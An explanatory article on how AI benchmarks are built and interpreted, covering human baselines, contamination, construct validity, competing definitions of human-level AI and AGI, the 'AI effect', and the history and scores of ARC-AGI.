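# Designing benchmarks that separate current AI from human-level ability, and the problem of moving goalposts

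## Benchmarks, human-level claims and moved goalposts

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another or with people. Most benchmarks resemble exams, with a few hundred or a few thousand questions, an answer key and a percentage score. Some are more ambitious and use tasks that people can do and current AI cannot. Their designers hope that a system's eventual success on these tasks will help them judge how close AI has come to human ability.

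AI systems have repeatedly passed tests meant to separate them from human-level ability, and each time people have disagreed about what that showed. Some say the system met the standard and critics then moved the goalposts, meaning they changed what counts as success after seeing that a system had met the old standard or soon would. Others say the test measured the wrong thing all along. Both sides talk about "human-level" AI, but the phrase has no definite meaning until someone specifies which group of people the AI must match and on what range of tasks.

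Contracts can depend on how artificial general intelligence is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had built such a system. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard described the deal and asked how the panel would decide.

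### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose a research group wants to know whether AI can plan an ordinary day, and writes a benchmark called Errands. This example and its numbers are invented. The benchmark has 100 items, or questions. Each item describes a household, including when the shops open, when the buses run, who needs the car and how long the dentist takes. The question is always what is the latest time one person can leave home and still get everything done.

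Exact matching gives one point for an answer identical to the key and none for any other. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied on exact matching for at least part of the score. The method is cheap and doesn't depend on a grader's judgment. But if the key is "10:40" and a model might answer "twenty to eleven", the benchmark's designers need to decide beforehand whether that counts. Otherwise, the benchmark will partly measure how well models follow the expected format.

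Bean and colleagues split a benchmark into the phenomenon (the ability of interest), the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim its designers make from the results. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the problems, and the metric is exact matching. In Errands, the phenomenon is everyday planning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A model might do well on Errands because it plans well or because it adds up minutes quickly.

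The group publishes 40 of its items, with answers, to show developers what they look like. It keeps the other 60 private, as a held-out set, so that nobody can train a system on them. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so a published item can easily end up in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier precaution against it. In 2015 the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote 60 new items for a test of language understanding and kept them in reserve, and they were still unpublished as of 2022.

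The group then pays 50 adults with no special training to work through the items with pencil and paper, at ten minutes per item, and they get 88% right. This score is the human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group on the same items under stated conditions. Professional dispatchers would probably do better, and the same adults without pencils would do worse.

The last part is the harness, the software around the model during a test. It controls what input the model gets, what it can store and what it can use. The group tries both a bare harness, which only gives the model the question and records its answer, and a richer one, which lets the model keep notes, run a small program and check its work before answering.

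| | 40 public items | 60 held-out items | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 adults, pencil and paper | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Model, bare harness | 65% | 55% | 59% |
| Same model, notes and a program | 95% | 80% | 86% |

The model's headline score is 86%, two points below people's. On the held-out items, though, it scored 80%, eight points below. People found both sets equally hard, so the model's better score on the public items suggests that it had seen those items, or similar ones, before. The held-out set is also small, with only 60 items. If they stand for a much larger pool of possible errands, the standard error of an 80% score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60), or about 5 points, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. The model's true score could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 90%, which ranges from well behind people to level with them. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues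 reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Three uses of a score

People use benchmark scores to compare models, track progress over the years, and measure the remaining gap between AI and human ability. A benchmark built to compare models often measures that gap poorly.

To compare models, a benchmark only has to score better models reliably higher than worse ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that a benchmark's value lies in this ability to distinguish models. An item that every model gets right or every model gets wrong contributes nothing to a ranking, so a designer who cares only about ranking can drop it, even if it tests something central to what people can do. Tracking progress also requires the items, scoring rule and harness to stay the same from year to year. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure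 of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with driving much of the field's progress because the test set is fixed, the same for everyone and inexpensive to rerun.

Measuring how far AI is from human-level ability also requires a human baseline, and only 32.4% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a comparison with one. The items need to cover the parts of the ability in sensible proportions, and there needs to be some reason to believe that the same score means the same thing for a person and a machine.

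A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its top and it can no longer distinguish them. Saturation alone does not establish how those systems compare with people. Akhtar and colleagues point out that models may reach human scores while the benchmark still separates them well. The best models may also bunch together at a low score, where the benchmark no longer ranks them even though none is close to solving it.

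A model's overall score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) can mislead. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented the benchmark's 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and for years developers quoted the overall score as a sign of a model's general ability. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used the answers of 1,000 freely downloadable models to 14,042 of the questions to estimate each question's difficulty with item response theory, a statistical method common in exam design. They found that the overall score mostly reflects recall of facts, and reasoning less. Someone who picked the top 50 models by overall score for a job heavy in reasoning would miss about 22% of the top 50 on the science and mathematics questions.

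This is a bigger problem for comparing models with people than for ranking models. A model that remembers far more than any person but reasons worse than most could get the same total score as a human expert, and the total alone would not show the difference.

Chollet's objection goes further, since it applies even to a test of a single skill. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with an ability they could have applied to many other things, so their skill is evidence of a general capacity. A machine's builders can program the skill in or, in Chollet's word, "buy" it with enough training data, so its chess may not be evidence of that capacity. Exams routinely rely on this inference from skill to general capacity without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. It bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep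 the arithmetic easy, and a model's success there would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Chollet does accept task performance as the right measure when the task is itself the goal, as when people only want a program that plays chess.

### Tests that machines passed between 1997 and 2023

What follows is history. None of these tests marks a limit of present AI.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the chess grandmaster Garry Kasparov. Chess had long served as a stand-in for thinking, but after the match it "suddenly became less important" in discussions of intelligence, according to Scientific American. Deep Blue chose its moves by simulating millions of possible moves and their consequences. Its abilities now look negligible beside those of the chess programs preinstalled on any laptop, according to the magazine Distillations.

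Recognising objects in photographs came next, in an annual competition that began in 2010 and drew on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. Every team trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored it on the same held-out pictures. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014. By 2017 it was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification track.

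*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports a human error rate of 5.1%, based on one trained annotator who labelled 1,500 pictures. That was about 1.7 percentage points lower than the error rate of the best program in that year's contest. Most human errors came from confusing similar categories or not realising that a category was on the list. The organisers expected people would soon need serious effort, expertise and time to outperform the best programs.

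Their prediction came true within months. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, which it called the first published case, as far as the team knew, of a program surpassing people on the challenge. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits ResNet, which won that year's competition with 3.57%.) The margin was 0.16 percentage points, or two or three pictures in 1,500, and chance alone could shift a result on that many pictures by about a point either way. The paper also acknowledged that the program still failed on pictures that people find easy, especially where the answer depended on context. ResNet's margin was larger but was still measured against the same annotator.

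The Winograd schemas were a test of common sense in language, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as a better alternative to the Turing test. They were modeled on an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators. Because only that word changes, a crude rule such as picking the nearest noun gets one sentence of the pair right and the other wrong. A program that guesses scores 50%, and people should score close to 100%.

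At a 2016 competition on Winograd schemas, no program did much better than chance. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in a February 2011 email to Davis that clever engineers would crack the schemas "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and others who had worked on the challenge from its early years, conceded in their history of it that success on the schemas was no substitute for common sense.

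School and professional examinations followed the same pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in 2020 and thought it was likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". They took many of its questions from practice material for such examinations, including the US Medical Licensing Examination. At publication, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, against 25% for random guessing. It was already ahead of paid crowd workers without special training, who scored 34.5%, but 46 points behind the estimate of 89.8% for experts. The team based that estimate on the scores of top test-takers where it could find them and on "an educated guess" where it could not.

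In March 2022 DeepMind's model Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Expert forecasters had expected 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla also scored more than 90% in four of the subjects, including high-school government and politics. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. In December 2023 Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, slightly above the estimated accuracy of human experts. This score also depended on how the test was run. Google had the model generate 32 worked answers to each question and took the majority answer where enough of them agreed. With five worked examples and a single answer, the same model scored 83.7%.

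### The "AI effect"

The AI effect is the observation that a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine does it. It is hard to trace who noticed this first, but Alan Turing came close in 1948, when he wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, dated more than a dozen versions of the saying and warned that its many wordings make it hard to trace. In the earliest of these, from 1971, Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with saying that AI is a collective name for problems we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer. Two versions date from 1979. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus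 of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, attributed the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" to the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

In *CV*, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and says the actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's wording, like Raphael's, is about the name of a research field, which loses its problems as it solves them. O'Toole gives the example of symbolic mathematics, where programs that factor polynomials and work out integrals began as AI and ended up in the study of algorithms. Tesler's wording is about people, many of whom define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and so conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence. McCorduck's chorus of critics fits this version.

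By the 1980s the saying had other variants, in which a program stops being AI once it is useful or once someone understands how it works. The version that books now repeat most often, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually attributed to John McCarthy, one of the field's founders. The earliest such attribution O'Toole found dates from October 2011, after McCarthy's death. It is also unclear who coined the term "AI effect". Chollet links it to McCorduck, but the passage he quotes describes the pattern without naming it, and Tesler credits the name only to "others".

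## Deciding what "human-level" will mean

A benchmark's designers can prevent some later arguments about what a pass shows by deciding what "human-level" means before they write any items. They have to specify the group of people, the range of tasks, and the conditions of access and effort. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) lists those conditions among the things that definitions often leave unstated. Designers also have to decide how reliable the system must be, how much it may cost to run, and how much practice it may have had.

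### Choosing the people, the tasks and the conditions

The comparison group could be typical adults, trained professionals or the best performers in the world. Deep Blue played one of the best chess players alive, the ImageNet programs were compared with a single trained annotator, and MMLU's designers compared models with an estimate of how well experts would score. In the invented Errands benchmark, the group was 50 adults with pencils. A model that matched them might still be useless to a courier firm whose dispatchers plan much better than they do.

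Errands covers a single skill. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, requires a much wider range, though its definitions have narrowed over the years. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* When robots kept struggling to handle objects, most definitions dropped physical tasks and kept what a person can do at a computer. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing, to computer tasks with economic value. These changes made the standard easier to meet, whereas "moving the goalposts" usually means making it harder.

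An average score is a poor guide to reliability. If mistakes fall at random, someone who gets 88% of errands right will complete five in a row without a mistake only about 53% of the time. Showing that a system is reliable also takes many test items. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a law firm that accepts defects in at most 3% of the memos that an AI tool drafts and a lawyer reviews. If 2 of 200 memos in a test are defective, the observed rate is only 1%, but the upper 95% confidence bound on the true rate is 3.11%, so the firm can't yet conclude that the tool meets its standard.

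Cost can separate two systems with the same score. In late 2024 OpenAI's model o3 did well on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Chollet, who created the puzzles, told Science News that o3 cost about $30 per puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. People spend about 30 seconds on one of the original puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark.

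The last choice is whether to consider how many examples a system needed to learn a task. A person can often do an unfamiliar task after seeing one or two examples, while a model may have trained on millions of similar ones. Published definitions of AGI disagree most sharply on this choice.

### What the published definitions choose

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes as acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition follows from Chollet's argument that developers can increase a system's skill by giving it more training data. The 2026 version of the benchmark counts the actions a system takes to solve an environment it has never seen and compares that with the number people need. It doesn't count reasoning or tool use between actions, so a system could match people's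 efficiency on this measure while using enormous amounts of computation.

OpenAI's charter instead requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, however it acquired its skills. ARC Prize calls a similar economic definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. The economic standard concerns something employers and governments already care about, but it's hard to apply in advance, since the best evidence would be AI actually replacing workers. OpenAI now seems less attached to the term AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles the company published in 2026 give AGI less prominence than the 2018 charter did.

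Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AI performance in 2023. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a "Competent" system on this scale performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and higher levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles. The researchers rated ChatGPT and Gemini "Emerging", meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The percentiles are less precise than they sound, because the proposal didn't say which tasks to use, how many of them a system must do well to count as general, or how to measure people's skill. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also objected that the scale treats every system as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of breadth instead.

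DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and use a representative sample of adults with upper secondary education as their comparison group. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public hackathon to build the tests.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI under this definition.

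| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
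| Total | 27% | 57% |

The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores for only these two models, so the 57% describes a system from 2025. The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all ten areas, which many people with degrees have not done.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that averaging the ten scores into one total lets exceptional performance in one area hide a complete absence in another. GPT-5 got no points for storing new long-term memories, but that area counts for only a tenth of the total. The geometric mean, another standard average, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so it would give GPT-5 a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

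The most recent and most informal of these definitions comes from Mollick (2026), *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, which asks whether an AI is "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on several large tasks, including reconstructing a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model did research that Mollick thought would have taken people months, and cross-checking found no major errors. But the first version was joyless and the second was childish. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but hadn't noticed any of them itself. Mollick's verdict was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". This verdict rests on one expert's judgment of a few projects, so it's better evidence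 of what the model can do than of how often it does it.

The same system can meet one definition of "human-level" and fail another. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under three other families, including Chollet's, and could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence about workers. Aguilera Briones selected and scored the definitions alone, so another scorer might disagree about details.

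Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys that put the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labor at 2116. The surveys predate the progress of 2026, but their dates for nearly the same event were 69 years apart.

### The case for dropping "AGI"

Some researchers think the term "AGI" does more harm than good. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that sharing the word creates an illusion of consensus about goals that people dispute. They also argue that a vague goal makes for bad science, because almost any result can count as progress towards it and none can refute it, and that calling a system "general" lets its builders put off deciding what it is for. They want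 researchers to pursue several specific goals, with more disciplines and communities helping to choose them. They are wary even of ARC-AGI, which they think has become one more leaderboard for companies to chase.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or people. She told Scientific American that different abilities can work against each other. Young children, for example, are flexible, fast learners, and for the same reason they are poor long-term planners.

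The main practical argument for keeping the term is that it's already in use. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, for example, depends on it. Meredith Ringel Morris, who led DeepMind's 2023 proposal, also thinks people appreciate having a practical definition of a controversial idea.

Benchmark designers seem to have a strong case for dropping the term "AGI". A test can check the claim that a system "plans a day's errands at least as well as the typical adult, for under a dollar", and adding "AGI" to that claim would only invite disagreement about what the term means. The designer would still have to show that the test measures planning, and words like "planning" and "reasoning" can be nearly as hard to define as "AGI".

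### Kinds of construct validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Evidence for it comes in several kinds.

Face validity, the weakest kind, means only that the items look right, as a puzzle about buses and dentists looks like everyday planning. Content validity requires the items to cover every important part of the ability. Errands would lack it if no item made the solver change a plan halfway through the day. Ecological validity means that the test resembles real life. Errands falls short here if it gives the solver a typed list of opening hours, since people planning real errands don't get one. Predictive validity means that scores forecast later performance. Errands would have it if the models that did best on it in January missed the fewest appointments when they managed people's calendars in June.

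The other kinds of validity compare a benchmark with other measures. Errands would have criterion validity if its scores agreed with an accepted standard, such as experienced dispatchers' ratings of the same models. It would have convergent validity if models that ranked high on it also ranked high on other planning tests. It would have discriminant validity if its ranking matched the rankings on those tests more closely than the ranking on a test of something else, such as mental arithmetic. If the Errands and arithmetic rankings match closely, Errands may just be measuring arithmetic.

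In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores didn't necessarily do better on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. They conclude that evaluators should measure how broadly and reliably a model performs instead of trying to measure intelligence. ARC Prize could reasonably answer that it never set out to predict which answers users like. Both positions are easier to assess when a benchmark's designers say what its scores should predict.

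### How well existing benchmarks do

The review by Bean and colleagues found that designers rarely supply this evidence. The team started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model screened them down to 522. Then 29 experts read those, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% drew their items entirely from data that was easy to get. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Two experts who independently coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between these percentages don't mean much.

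Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, studied how models behave on benchmarks rather than what designers wrote about them, as Bean and colleagues had. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose results depended on answer formatting, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. If benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, two reasoning tests should rank models similarly, and a reasoning test and a knowledge test should agree less.

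Rankings on reasoning tests often agreed with rankings on knowledge tests as closely as with rankings on other reasoning tests. But among safety benchmarks, tests of the same concept, such as bias, often had correlations near or below zero. When the team used shared scoring format and shared concept to predict how closely two benchmarks agreed, format had about twice the weight of concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

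The bias test BBQ shows how a benchmark can measure something other than what it was designed to measure. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy rankings were closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests.

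The method can detect real differences. Researchers designed tests of over-refusal, which is when a model declines harmless requests, to capture something that ordinary refusal tests miss, and the two kinds of test ranked models in nearly opposite orders. The overlap between knowledge and reasoning is harder to interpret. The tests may be bad, or some models may be better at everything, which Desai and colleagues' analysis doesn't rule out. If so, the overlap may not last. In Krakauer's 2026 analysis of four benchmarks, which Reynolds cites, a single common factor explained 92% of the variation among models in 2023–2024 but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. A benchmark that tracks reasoning well may stop doing so with the next generation of models.

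### What a pass and a fail each show

A necessary test is one that every human-level system would pass, so failing it rules a system out. If only human-level systems would pass a test, it is sufficient, and a pass shows that the system is human-level. Most benchmarks are meant to be necessary tests, but people then read them as sufficient. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that they usually treat solving a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having the ability it tests.

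Human-level systems sometimes fail real tests and lesser systems sometimes pass them, so it helps to use probabilities. Suppose that, before the test, there's a 10% chance that a system is human-level, and that human-level systems pass 95% of the time while lesser ones pass 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, about 100 are human-level, and 95 of those pass. Of the other 900, 270 also pass. So 95 of the 365 systems that pass are human-level, or about 26%. Of the 635 that fail, only 5 are human-level, which is under 1%.

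A system that fails is therefore almost certainly not human-level. One that passes is still probably not human-level, though passing raises the chance that it is from 10% to 26%. The size of that increase depends mostly on the 30%.

| Lesser systems that pass | Chance of human level after a pass | Chance of human level after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 26% | 0.8% |
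| 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

The last column hardly changes for most of the table. If one person replaces the 30% with 5% and another replaces it with 60%, they will agree about what a fail means but disagree completely about what a pass means. This is a large part of why people argue when a system passes a famous test, even when they all accept the score.

The pass rate for lesser systems is also very hard to measure. When a benchmark comes out, the pass rate among existing systems is close to zero, but only because the designers picked tasks that those systems fail. The relevant rate is that of later systems, whose developers know about the test and may have trained them on thousands of similar items. "The Winograd Schema Challenge" in effect put this rate far too low.

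Reynolds gives a general reason for expecting such surprises. Passing tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning is consistent with a system being generally capable, but it is equally consistent with narrower hypotheses, such as that the system does well only when the format is familiar, the task is short, or the training data overlapped with the test. Changing the format or making the tasks much longer would help to choose between these hypotheses, but adding a fifth subject in the same format would not.

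The same goes for adding a second benchmark. If systems below human level pass it 30% of the time regardless of how they did on the first, then passing both raises the chance that a system is human-level to 53%. But if the same shortcut works on both, so that 90% of the systems below human level that passed the first also pass the second, then passing both raises the chance to only 27%, barely more than passing one does.

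The 95% pass rate for human-level systems could also be wrong. A human-level system might fail because the harness garbles its input or the scoring rejects its answer format. If that happened often enough that only 60% of human-level systems passed, a system that failed would still have about a 6% chance of being human-level, instead of under 1%.

The points above concern only the inference from a score to an ability. Claiming that the system can do a job takes further steps, and Reynolds argues that each needs its own evidence. For example, companies advertised AI legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved real documents. When researchers tested them, the tools hallucinated in response to more than 17% of queries.

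## Choosing tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard

One way to build a necessary test of human-level ability is to look for tasks that almost anyone can do but the best AI systems can't. ARC-AGI is the fullest attempt. Chollet published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, released a second in 2025 and a third in 2026. AI systems now score near the top of all three.

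### Intelligence as efficient learning

ARC-AGI grew out of Chollet's point that developers can buy skill with training data. If they can, a test of intelligence has to take account of what a system knew beforehand and how much it practised. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The full definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a single task, the definition comes down roughly to a ratio:

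intelligence ≈ generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how different the task is from anything the system has met before. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the practice it then got. The full measure averages over a stated range of tasks. Suppose two systems both get 88% on Errands, one after seeing three worked examples and the other after three million. By this definition, the second system is much less intelligent because it needed far more experience to reach the same score.

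Nobody can calculate the ratio exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. ARC-AGI approximates it through the choice of tasks. Its puzzles rely only on a short list of priors that nearly all people share, and each has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposed definition of intelligence, agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Someone can learn slowly and still reason very well about what they know. If that's right, ARC-AGI tests an important part of intelligence but not all of it.

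### A puzzle with one rule

The priors come from what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of ideas about the world that people have from very early in life. *ARC-AGI-3* lists the ones its designers rely on. Objects persist, move and block one another. Shapes can be symmetrical and can have an inside and an outside. Things fall and bounce, and some act with a purpose. The designers rule out language and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go".

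In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A grid can have up to 30 by 30 cells and up to ten colours. The puzzle below is invented and much smaller than most. 0 stands for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow.

```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
3 3 3 0     3 3 3 0    3 3 3 0     3 3 3 0    3 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0
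3 0 3 0  →  3 4 3 0    3 0 0 0  →  3 0 0 0    3 0 0 3 0 3 0 0 0  →  ?
3 3 3 0     3 3 3 0    3 3 3 0     3 3 3 0    3 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0
```

In the first example, yellow fills the inside of a green ring. In the second, the shape has a gap, so it has no inside and nothing changes. In the test, the two black cells inside the left-hand shape should therefore turn yellow, and the right-hand shape should stay the same.

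Both examples also fit another rule, that a black cell turns yellow if all eight cells around it are green. This rule would leave the test grid unchanged, since each black cell in the left-hand ring has another black cell beside it. People tend to pick the right rule because the idea of an inside comes naturally to them. Memorising this puzzle wouldn't help with the next one, which would have a different rule.

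### What each version changed

The first competition on version 1, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search. Its program tried combinations of simple operations, such as rotating a grid or filling a shape, until one reproduced all the examples. Most entries worked this way for the next three years. The method works as long as the rules are short. With 100 operations to choose from, there are a million possible sequences of three, which a computer can check quickly, but a trillion sequences of six.

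Version 2 kept the grids and made the rules longer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists resistance to brute-force search among its design goals. It reports that AI models at the time could apply one rule but struggled when several rules interacted or when a rule changed with the context. The models also failed to interpret symbols as standing for something. A version 2 puzzle based on the green ring might include a small legend showing which colour should fill which shape, and the legend might apply only to shapes that touch the edge of the grid. People typically need a few minutes for a version 2 puzzle.

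The change made search harder, but search can still solve some of the puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public version 2 puzzles. It looks for short programs that explain the examples, using hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search, and takes about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

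ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with games. A grid puzzle gives the solver all the relevant information at the start, and ARC Prize wanted to test whether an AI agent could find it for itself. The games have "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

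Brute force was a problem here too. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning program learned which actions changed the screen and otherwise relied on chance to find a winning combination. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. For the full release, ARC Prize set a limit of one win per 10,000 tries for random play on a level, though it tolerated some lucky wins on the opening levels. The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined.

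### Playing one of the games

*ARC-AGI-3* names exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning as the abilities that version 3 tests. All four come up in ls20, a public game that looks like a maze.

The player starts by exploring. The screen doesn't show which piece the player controls, so the obvious first step is to press each key and see what moves, then bump into things to find out which are walls. Modelling means working out rules that predict what each action will do. In ls20, stepping on a switch changes an icon on the other side of the screen. A player who watches only the area around the piece will conclude that the switch does nothing.

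Goal-setting means deciding what to aim for when nobody has said how to win. An icon that responds to a switch probably matters, so a sensible guess is that the player has to set it correctly and then reach a particular place. Planning means finding a short route that does both without using up the player's three lives. If the level doesn't end when expected, the player has to revise either the guess about the goal or their understanding of the rules behind it. Pressing keys at random wins the opening level about once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

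### Scores since 2020

ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set. Its questions pass through the companies' servers, so there's a small risk that they leak. Competition entries are tested on a fully private set and have to run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists their computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Scores on the public set are weaker evidence than scores on either of these sets.

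| Version | Date | System | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | Private set |
| 1 | 2024 | Best competition result | 53.5% | Private set |
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% | Semi-private set |
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% | Semi-private set, far more computing |
| 2 | May 2025 | Leading models | below 5% | ARC Prize's leaderboard |
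| 2 | November 2025 | Competition winner (NVARC) | 24% | Private set, $0.20 per puzzle |
| 2 | December 2025 | Poetiq, using GPT-5.2 | 75% | Public set, under $8 per puzzle |
| 2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | ARC Prize's leaderboard |
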